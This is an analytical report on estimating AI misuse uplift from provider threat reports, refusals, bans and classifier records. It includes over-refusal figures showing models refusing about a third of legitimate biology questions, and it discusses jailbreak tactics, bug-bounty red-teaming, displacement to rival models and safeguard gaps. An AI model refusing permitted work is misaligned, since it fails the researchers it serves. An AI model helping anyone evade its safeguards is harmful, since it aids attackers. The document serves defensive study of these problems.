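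Suppose a provider draws n groups at random from all the malicious groups using its models and finds none that gained a new capability. Some of the groups it didn't examine may still have gained one. If a share p of all the groups did, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small samples, that limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

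If the 40 or so networks that OpenAI had reported by October 2025 were a random sample, and none had gained a new capability, the upper limit on the share of such networks that gained one would be 3/40, or 7.5%. Up to 75 in every 1,000 could have gained a new capability without making it surprising that none of the 40 had. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 networks with no such gain, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

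The actual evidence is thinner. OpenAI's finding of no novel offensive capabilities concerned cyber operations, and its October 2025 report described only three. The shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%.

The networks weren't a random sample either, since detection and publication both favour some cases over others. We can adjust the limit for this bias if we guess its size. If the provider is half as likely to catch and report a network that gained a new capability as one that didn't, the 7.5% limit becomes 14%. If it is a tenth as likely, the limit becomes 45%. A bias in the other direction would lower the limit.

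Outcomes missing from a few dozen cases sometimes turn up later. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian one Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. This isn't evidence of uplift, because OpenAI saw the operators use its models mainly to write reports to a superior and in most cases did not see them create campaign content. But anyone who had concluded from the earlier cases that operations of this rank never use ChatGPT would have been wrong.

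The rule of three ignores whatever an analyst believed beforehand, and it assumes that the provider would recognise a new capability in any network it examined. A Bayesian calculation makes both explicit. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is giving some malicious group real uplift. If it is, the provider would notice and say so 20% of the time, and therefore stay silent 80% of the time. If it isn't, the provider would always be silent. After hearing nothing, the analyst should believe in real uplift with probability:

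(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

So silence lowers the analyst's estimate only from 50% to 44%. If the provider would notice real uplift 95% of the time, silence would lower it to about 5%. The size of the drop depends on the provider's chance of noticing, which threat reports don't include.

Several reports that reveal no uplift are stronger evidence against it than one, but only if each had a separate chance of revealing it. If five independent reports each had a 20% chance of revealing real uplift and none did, a 50% belief that uplift exists would fall to about 25%. If the uplift comes through a channel the provider never monitors, the fifth report adds nothing to the first.

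In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in a related search. It wrote that its threat intelligence work had found no universal jailbreaks (methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole subject) in private online spaces. It added that this might mean there were none, or that its searchers had failed to get into the places where such jailbreaks might be found.

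### Estimating what was missed

A provider could estimate its detection rate with planted test accounts. Testers would open accounts without telling the investigators, behave like malicious users, and count how many accounts the provider catches. If it catches 20 out of 100, its detection rate is about 20%, with a margin of error from roughly 13% to 29%. If it had also caught 400 real malicious users, it could estimate that about 2,000 existed, or between 1,400 and 3,000 allowing for that margin.

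This works only if the planted accounts resemble real ones. If testers make only blunt requests, they will measure only how well the company catches blunt requests. A group that spreads its work over several months is hard to imitate, and the company may be reluctant to let testers carry a realistic weapons project very far.

Anthropic already runs some of the easier tests. Its February report describes sending identical sets of prompts to its own platform and two cloud services to check that the classifiers block the same content on each. It also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 have been active in an average month since May 2025. But the hackers work from registered accounts on eight supplied questions. Both programmes test whether a filter blocks a known request, not how often investigators find a malicious user they didn't know about.

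Tests also provide no information about places where nobody runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that was open while Anthropic was writing its February report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors talk with Claude and rate it. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled logging, so ordinary monitoring would have shown no flags. Anthropic later admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

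The repair produced a search with a known total, which is rare in this field. About 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have served harmless or harmful ends.

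For the 50,000 people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 seriously malicious contractor in 17,000 if the check would have exposed every one. If it would have exposed only 20% of them, the limit rises to about 1 in 3,300. Anthropic could narrow this uncertainty by comparing the 378 flagged red-team transcripts with the total number of red-team transcripts on the platforms, since red-teamers are in effect planted users. The result would still apply only to paid contractors holding mostly short conversations, and ordinary Claude users may be quite different.

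Capture-recapture avoids the need for planted accounts. Ecologists use it to count animals: they catch and tag some, release them, and see how many of a second catch carry tags. Two AI companies could do the same with malicious groups. Suppose company A finds 40 groups and company B finds 30, with 12 on both lists. Company B has found 12 of A's 40, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all groups, then its 30 groups imply a total of 100:

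total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the companies have found 58 different groups, so both have missed an estimated 42.

The estimate requires a fixed population of groups that could appear on either list, correct matching between the lists, and independent searches. At least one company must also be equally likely to find every group. These conditions are hard to meet. When one company tips off the other, more groups appear on both lists and the estimated total is too low. Groups that both companies can easily find have the same effect. When groups tend to choose one provider and stay with it, fewer appear on both lists and the estimated total is too high. The estimate leaves out any group so careful that neither company could ever find it.

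Some real matches exist, such as the influence actor that both OpenAI and Anthropic caught. An email address also helped OpenAI match its Chinese-language phishing group to groups tracked by the security companies Volexity and Proofpoint. The activity of some Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign described by Trellix, another security company, but OpenAI couldn't confirm who was behind the accounts. OpenAI reports these matches one at a time. To estimate the total, the companies would have to compare complete lists, including the groups they chose not to publish.

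An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions about the missed groups can calculate worst-case bounds instead. The lower bound assumes that no missed group gained a new capability, and the upper bound assumes that every one did. The table below gives these bounds for the two companies, assuming they were correct that no group they caught had gained a new capability. The total number of groups is still estimated by capture-recapture, so the table also shows how much the bounds depend on the number of groups both companies caught.

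| Groups on both lists | Found by at least one company | Estimated total | Missed by both | Possible share with a new capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0–17% |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 0–42% |
| 4 | 66 | 300 | 234 | 0–78% |

The upper bounds are deliberately pessimistic. Hardly anyone would expect all 234 missed groups in the last row to have gained a new capability, but a company would need evidence about the groups it didn't catch to defend a lower figure. That evidence might come from victims or from a later search of old conversations. The two companies caught more groups in the last row than in the first, but they can rule out much less.

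## What refusals and blocked requests show

A provider can read the requests it blocked even if it doesn't know how many malicious users it missed. Each blocked request shows that someone wanted help, what they asked for, and that the safeguard worked that time. But uplift depends on the answer, which the person never received. Suppose a classifier blocks a question about growing a dangerous virus. The model might have answered incorrectly, a trained virologist might already have known the answer, or an amateur might have had no laboratory in which to use it. In each of these cases the block prevented no uplift, but the record would look the same if the answer had been the one step the person was missing.

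One block doesn't show that the safeguard would block the same request again. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found identical prompts in public chat logs that a model had refused in one conversation and answered in another.

Some refusals have nothing to do with misuse. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines 450 programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and finds explicit refusals in 138. They were most common, at 62.9%, when the user wanted non-text output, which the model could not produce. The sample over-represents refusals, which are much rarer in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports refusals in under 1% of responses in WildChat and about 2.5% in LMSYS,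 another public collection.

Whether a request is refused also depends on which company receives it. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The same question from the same scientist could therefore appear in one company's refusal records but not in another's. Mahato also added outside filters to Claude Opus and tested the combination on matched pairs of risky and harmless questions. Claude's own refusals were 55.3 percentage points more frequent on the risky questions. One filter narrowed that gap by 4.3 points, and the other left it unchanged. Someone who looked only at the final refusal rate might have attributed Claude's own refusals to the filters.

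### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's safeguards intervened to very different degrees in its five biological cases from 2026, which allows a rough natural comparison. The company describes the people involved as working scientists and withholds their names and countries, as well as the technical details.

| Subject of the work | What the classifiers did | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
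| Chikungunya virus | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | The research continued, and the platform sent refused requests to another company's model |
| Bird flu | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of mainly clerical help |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Did not block the work | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application |
| Animal venoms | Left the work largely alone | Claude helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and a program to design new ones |
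| Toxins | Left the work largely alone | Claude helped redesign toxins and write progress reports for a national programme |

In the chikungunya case, the block stopped Claude from writing the application but apparently did not stop the research. The platform's developer knew that Claude's safeguards annoyed the scientists who used it, and had built a fallback to a competitor's model before Anthropic banned anyone. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of this fallback. Anthropic doesn't report how the competitor's model responded, so we know that Claude gave no help with the blocked application, but not how much AI helped the project as a whole.

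The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical after reading the exchanges in detail, which fits its understanding that neither model can do expert-level biology. The company adds that a more capable Claude model would have provided substantially more uplift. That is plausible, but it also makes the safeguards look more effective, and Anthropic reports no test of a stronger model on the same questions.

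The orthopoxvirus case gives some idea of what a stronger model can do. In about an hour, Opus 5 gave a reseller's customer the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans for a proposal. The classifiers allowed the request because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Scientists usually spend far longer on a grant application, so this looks like a large efficiency gain. It is not evidence of new capability, since a laboratory equipped for such work presumably employs people who can write a proposal. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the hypothesis was any good.

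Few requests were blocked in the venom and toxin cases because Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds. The venom researcher said the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in progress reports. An analyst who measured concern by counting blocks would have ranked these two projects near the bottom.

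Across the five cases, Claude gave more substantial help where the scientists had freer access to stronger models. But the scientists, subjects and tasks differed as well, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safeguards. For a fair test, similar scientists would need to attempt the same task with and without the safeguards.

Anthropic's 30-day sweep, which found roughly 35 research efforts, started from who the users were rather than from blocked requests, so it could find projects that had never triggered a block. Some of the efforts had notable potential for harmful use, and Claude's help with these ranged from organising documents to substantially speeding up research. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 35 had requests blocked. If only five had, a study of blocked requests alone would have missed about 30 of them.

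Anthropic offers the cases as evidence of state-linked research, not of an imminent threat. It also draws two conclusions about its own defences. First, it concludes that these actors routinely evade its access controls, and the cases do show such evasion. Second, it concludes from the chikungunya and bird flu cases that its classifiers "robustly guard" the subjects they were designed to restrict. This second conclusion is harder to support with selected cases, because they would not include classifier failures that nobody noticed.

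### When low uplift measures the safeguard

Low observed uplift on a guarded system may reflect the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. For example, Claude gave a bird flu researcher clerical help, but the researcher was using two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers guarded the better ones. The finding therefore doesn't show that Claude in general adds little to virology.

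An invented example separates the quantities involved. Suppose experts score an actor's project plan out of 100:

| What the actor uses | Score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20 |
| The guarded model | 25 |
| A rival's more permissive model | 55 |
| The same model without safeguards | 70 |

The provider's records show an uplift of 5 points, which is correct for the guarded model. Without safeguards, the uplift would be 50 points. If the blocked actor switches to the rival's model, the safeguards have lowered the final score by only 15 points, from 70 to 55, rather than by 45, and AI in general has still raised it by 35 points.

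The provider's own records contain none of these three figures, and which one matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards, should use the 50 points. If it wants to know what its filters achieve while the rival's model is available, it should use the 15. A government that wants to know how much AI helps this actor should use the 35.

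Displacement is sometimes visible to the company that blocked the request. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, a help page for developers, suggests retrying blocked requests on the older Sonnet 4 and says developers can automate the switch. This is a sensible remedy for false alarms. It also means Anthropic may hold both the blocked request and the weaker model's answer, and could study what the user did next. When a user moves to another company's model, Anthropic usually sees only that the requests stop.

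Safeguards don't always prevent a study from measuring what a model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards. Uplift measured under those conditions is probably closer to what the model would provide without them.

### An influence operation that ChatGPT refused to plan

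OpenAI had an unusual chance to see what happened after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part plan, which included negative social media comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and attempts to stir up anger about American tariffs.

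ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of October, they asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed five of the six parts of the original plan, leaving out only the positive comments about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on several platforms from late October onwards. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. In other reports, the user described running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally, though OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

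A provider's records usually don't show how a campaign would have gone without the model. In this case, the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and we don't know how much ChatGPT's advice would have improved it. The group didn't need ChatGPT to launch the campaign, and if the refusal caused any delay, it was probably no more than about two weeks.

The campaign attracted almost no attention. The YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, most of the posts on X and the art site Pixiv had no engagement, and the most popular meme reached 108 views. There are better explanations for this failure than the refusal. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user's unit also had little success elsewhere. Of its more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments.

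Better writing might not have helped much either. OpenAI's report also describes a Russian network that produced seven tweets from a single prompt. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. If the anti-Takaichi campaign also lacked an audience, the refusal withheld little uplift, because ChatGPT couldn't supply one.

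OpenAI learned all this because the user came back for help polishing the status report. If the user had asked Qwen instead, OpenAI's record of the campaign might have ended with what looked like a successful refusal. A high refusal rate can be just as misleading when the user keeps using the same model. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to build spyware even though Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests.

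### What users do after a refusal

Public chat logs can help show whether refusals make people give up. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so simply comparing refused and answered users is misleading. Kireyev avoided this problem by using the randomness of the models' responses as a natural experiment. He matched refused prompts with nearly identical prompts that the same model answered, and adjusted statistically for remaining differences in content and risk. He then compared how often the users wrote again.

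The adjustment changed the estimates a lot. For a model called Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue before the adjustment and only 3 points less likely after it. Kireyev had precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 points, with the largest fall for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect.

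Refusals discourage some people, but others persist. Among users of GPT-3.5 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or escalated it. This figure excludes people who stopped writing after a refusal. Tactics resembling a jailbreak appeared in 17.3% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, compared with 4.6% after the model had answered.

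Kireyev's data don't show what people did after the conversation ended. Someone who stopped writing may have abandoned the idea or switched to another model, such as DeepSeek, and the log would be the same in either case. The people in these logs were also mostly enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to determined criminals.

The method also works only when a model answers some risky requests and refuses similar ones, which limits its use for studying serious misuse. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev had too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. A classifier that blocked a dangerous subject every time would leave no answered requests to compare. Providers could still follow blocked accounts beyond one conversation to see whether the users try a weaker model or return with the same project a month later.

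### Grading the answers nobody received

A provider, unlike outsiders, has both the blocked requests and the model that would have answered them. It could take a random sample of these requests, generate answers under tight security with a version of the model without safeguards, and ask experts to grade them. Without knowing which was which, the experts would compare each answer with what a person could find in the same time using a search engine. They would judge whether the answer was correct, whether it would be new to someone with the asker's apparent training, and whether that person could act on it.

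Suppose experts grade 200 blocked requests this way and find 120 harmless. The unguarded model answers 30 of the other 80 incorrectly, and a search engine does as well as the model on another 35. The block withheld real help in the remaining 15 cases, or 7.5% of the sample. If a permissive rival model matches the answer in 10 of those, only 5 blocks (2.5%) withheld help the asker could not easily get elsewhere. A provider could publish these percentages without revealing any of the requests.

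OpenAI used a similar design before releasing GPT-4o, as described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The questions covered every main stage from the initial idea to release, and a specialist firm helped write the grading rubrics. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o gives an estimate of the effect of refusals, and comparing the research version with the internet gives an estimate of the unguarded model's uplift. But OpenAI designed the questions itself, whereas real blocked requests would also show what actual users already understand and where they are stuck.

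Measuring what a chatbot adds requires a comparison with internet search alone. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticises an early exercise in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. No group worked with the internet alone, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. Later studies included such a group. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and GPT-4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

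Grading rubrics can also use the wrong baseline. Under the rubric in *WildSEEK* (2026), an answer fails if a harmful actor would be "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. This compares the actor before and after reading, not with someone who spent the same time on a search engine. A correct paragraph from a public textbook could therefore fail while providing no uplift.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a rival AI model, Kimi K3, as its baseline. In a trial, novices worked on a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, without knowing which. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but comparing them can't establish that, because two equally helpful models would also have similar scores. The sample was also small and included one significant outlier.

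Cheaper methods don't yet replace expert graders. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, provides 542 expert-written items that test whether a model refuses the right questions, but not how useful its answers would have been. Mahato tested whether AI graders could reliably judge the content that remains in an answer. After 7,200 judgements, none met the standards he had set in advance.

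Experts also disagree, even about answers they can read. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, an Anthropic safety leader distinguishes plausible text from "giving someone what they’d need to act". OpenAI said one of the examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm, while several experts said the risk was no longer theoretical. Graders would need to agree on criteria before seeing any answers, and their verdicts would be more convincing if they didn't work for the provider.

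### Turning blocks and bans into delay

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure how much time an attacker loses to safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example involves a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could give real help with large-scale harm. The threat comes from novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

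Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps needed to cause the harm. Paid red-teamers then try to get the model with safeguards to answer them, while the developer records how many requests each person gets answered and how long it takes. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

The developer doesn't ban anyone during this test, because constant bans would leave the red-teamers little time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods that testers can't use. The result is E(r), the total time a person needs to get r requests past the safeguards,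 including time lost to bans.

An uplift model then converts time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates R for a world without its AI assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

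The results of the safeguard test determine the success curve for the guarded assistant:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time without safeguards. A novice who needs r answers would get them in time r/Q without safeguards, and safeguards add E(r) to that time. In this model, blocks and bans reduce risk because some people give up before they get far enough to succeed.

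The paper's formula for the world without the assistant uses the unguarded model's success curve. This appears to be a misprint, since the paper defines a separate curve for that world. Taken literally, the formula would make every guarded model's uplift zero or negative.

Suppose 100 novices a year each spend ten weeks on an attempt, or 1,000 weeks in total. Each week adds 0.0005 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.002 points with the unguarded model. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.005 a year without AI, or one every 200 years, and 0.02 with the unguarded model, or one every 50 years. If novices using the guarded model spend a week evading safeguards for every useful week, progress halves and the expected number falls to 0.01, which cuts the uplift from 0.015 to 0.005. If they also spend a week replacing banned accounts for every useful week,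 the uplift falls to about 0.0017.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and acknowledge that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to succeed | A better model shortens the work to days |
| The number of attempts per year is fixed | Publicity about an easier method attracts more people |
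| Attempts are independent | Attackers share a working jailbreak |
| AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | AI also makes a successful attack more damaging |
| Novices make the same requests in the same order, but take longer | Blocked users switch to another model or stop using AI |
| Novices benefit from only a fixed number of requests a day | AI agents make use of thousands of requests a day |

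The assumption that novices keep making the same requests leaves out displacement and so can produce strange results. In the example above, if each useful week requires five weeks of evasion, the model predicts about 0.0033 successful attacks a year, fewer than the 0.005 expected without AI. The guarded assistant appears to make the world safer by wasting attackers' time, but in reality they would stop using it. A developer could correct this by never letting the guarded success curve fall below the curve for a world without the assistant. If a permissive rival is available, the second curve should include the rival's help.

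Records of real enforcement could test some of the model's inputs. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of the ban. Even ten such bans might delay a project by only a month or two. The operator also served dozens of scientists, so regaining access once could help all of them, but the model treats every attempt as separate. Those customers were trained researchers, so a safety case about novices would not cover them.

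Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily. Their argument depends on the developer continuing to test its safeguards after release and fixing serious weaknesses within a month. In a simulation with example values, risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves enough time for the repair. They concede that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

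## Two readings of one set of banned accounts

AI providers disclose most banned accounts only as part of a total, but Anthropic has released details about several hundred, including which hacking techniques their owners wanted help with and how much risk the company thought each owner posed. Two analyses of these accounts came out within about two weeks of each other in 2026. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecommunications company's annual study of cyberattacks, concluded that AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, written for Anthropic by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), concluded that the attackers were becoming more dangerous. The two conclusions are compatible, and neither analysis measured uplift directly.

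### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found more such accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the account holder was interested in.

Anthropic summarised the activity on each account. The team then matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques by stage of attack. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques, or about 17 observations per account. An observation doesn't necessarily mean an attack took place, because, as Verizon explains, the data include people who had Claude write code for a technique as well as people who had Claude carry it out.

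Anthropic also gave each actor a score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the actor's intent is, how skilled the actor seems, threat intelligence, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of actual or potential consequences |

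"Vulnerability" here refers to Claude, not to a weakness in a victim's defences, as it usually does. Interfaces that let the model act automatically, such as the coding agent Claude Code, score highest. Claude grades the actor's technical skill from the prompts and the tools used.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any one of them is zero, the risk is zero. This works for forecasting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, and they describe two that multiplication would hide. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so the product is zero, even though the model helped a great deal. In the other, a criminal has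 built working malware with Claude but has no known victim yet.

Adding the parts keeps such cases visible, but the resulting scores are, in Guru and colleagues' words, "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". For example, two hypothetical actors could both total 60, one with 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, and the other with 20 for each. Multiplying the parts, each as a fraction of its maximum, gives 0 for the first actor and 0.22 for the second. The average score can therefore rise without a rise in expected damage.

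The nine risk models in Barrett and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* are meant to predict damage. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimate how AI changes each of the four factors in expected harm, such as the number of attackers. Anthropic's logs can't supply most of those figures.

### What the account holders wanted

Most of the 832 actors wanted help preparing attacks. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of them (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code so that they evade security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network. The median actor used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues suggest that such breadth might have been a sign of a well-resourced team five years ago.

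The 54 actors who sought help with lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique was as good a marker of a high-risk actor. Several techniques, including stealing stored passwords and installing web shells (hidden programs for controlling a server), were three to five times as common among the highest-scoring actors as in the whole sample. Phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-scoring actors.

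The change over time attracted the most attention. Anthropic rated 33.5% of actors medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1% in the second. Use of Claude to find out which user accounts exist on a system, known as account discovery, rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers, including less skilled ones, increasingly use AI after breaking into a network. They concede that improved detection may have contributed to the increase in risk ratings.

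A request for account-discovery code is weaker evidence of a break-in than it seems, because someone can make it while writing malware, before they have a victim.

Anthropic's statements of the conclusion vary in strength. Guru and colleagues write that the rise in ratings suggests AI is helping attackers conduct "increasingly sophisticated cyber operations with greater ease". Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary published the same day, first states flatly that malicious actors are using AI in ways that make them more dangerous. It later calls the rise "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat, and this more cautious wording fits the data best. The trade press preferred the stronger version, as in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

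### Verizon's count of known tools

Verizon received 11 months of the same data, covering 793 actors. The median actor sought help with 15 techniques, and a few with as many as 40 or 50. Verizon wanted to know whether attackers were using AI for well-known techniques or for ones that defenders rarely see. MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, also lists known malware and hacking tools and the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many of these tools use each technique in Anthropic's data, assuming that a technique few tools use is rare in practice.

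The median was 55 known tools. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known tool or none, such as tampering with the firmware that runs before a computer's operating system starts. Verizon concluded that AI is mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". On this view, organisations need to respond faster but don't need to reinvent their defences.

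Verizon added that its assessment might be out of date by the time it was published. In its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon also noted that the report's data predate the latest frontier models.

Fewer than 1% of the 793 actors, or seven at most, had a high or critical risk rating. If Verizon used the same categories as Guru and colleagues, nearly all of the increase from 33.5% to 56.1% came from a larger share of actors being rated medium rather than low. They may not have, because they describe the rating differently. Verizon mentions the number of detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform used, which could be a simplified description of the same score or a description of an earlier version.

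The two readings are compatible. Imagine a criminal who asked Claude for phishing emails in April 2025 and for help with account discovery in January 2026. Guru and colleagues would see growing danger in the move to a later and riskier stage of attack, while Verizon would see two techniques that have been familiar for years. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers who use AI inside a network behave like other attackers there, so existing detection tools can catch them. Their employer, Vectra, sells such tools, but the argument doesn't depend on which product a defender buys.

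### Could better detection explain the rise?

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise in medium-or-higher ratings. If each half of the year contained 416 accounts, the margin of error on the 22.6-point increase would be about 6.6 points. A change in which accounts entered the sample is a more plausible explanation, and comparing odds shows how large that change would have to be.

The odds of a medium-or-higher rating are the share of actors with that rating divided by the share without it. They were 0.335/0.665 = 0.50 in the first half of the year and 0.561/0.439 = 1.28 in the second, so they rose about 2.5-fold. The odds in a sample depend on both the population and the selection process:

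odds in sample = odds in population × (chance that a medium-or-higher account enters the sample / chance that a low-risk account does)

The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and that left enough detail to analyse. If medium-or-higher-risk accounts became 2.5 times more likely to meet all three conditions, relative to low-risk ones, that could produce the whole increase without any change in the underlying population.

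Suppose 1,000 medium-or-higher-risk accounts and 2,000 low-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. In the first half, 10% of each group enters the sample, giving 100 and 200 accounts, so 33% of the sample is medium risk or higher. In the second half, detection of the riskier group improves and 25% of it enters the sample, while the rate for low-risk accounts stays at 10%. The sample now has 250 and 200 accounts, so 56% of it is medium risk or higher. It has also grown from 300 accounts to 450, although the number of accounts misusing the model has not changed.

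Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, examined whether steroid inhalers affected deaths among 240 people in hospital with chronic lung disease and COVID-19. The study had no record of people with severe COVID-19 who never reached hospital and recovered at home. To correct for this, they divided the odds ratio they observed by an estimate of how much selection had distorted it. Depending on what they assumed about the missing patients, the corrected ratio ranged from 0.81, which would favour the inhalers, to 1.28, which would count against them.

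The table applies the same correction to Anthropic's figures. It assumes that the sample matched the population in the first half of the year.

| Change in the relative chance that a medium-or-higher account enters the sample | Corrected odds ratio | Corrected share rated medium or higher in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by a fifth | 3.2 | 61.5% |
| No change | 2.5 | 56.1% |
| Rises 1.5-fold | 1.7 | 46.0% |
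| Doubles | 1.3 | 39.0% |
| Rises 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 33.8% |
| Triples | 0.8 | 29.9% |

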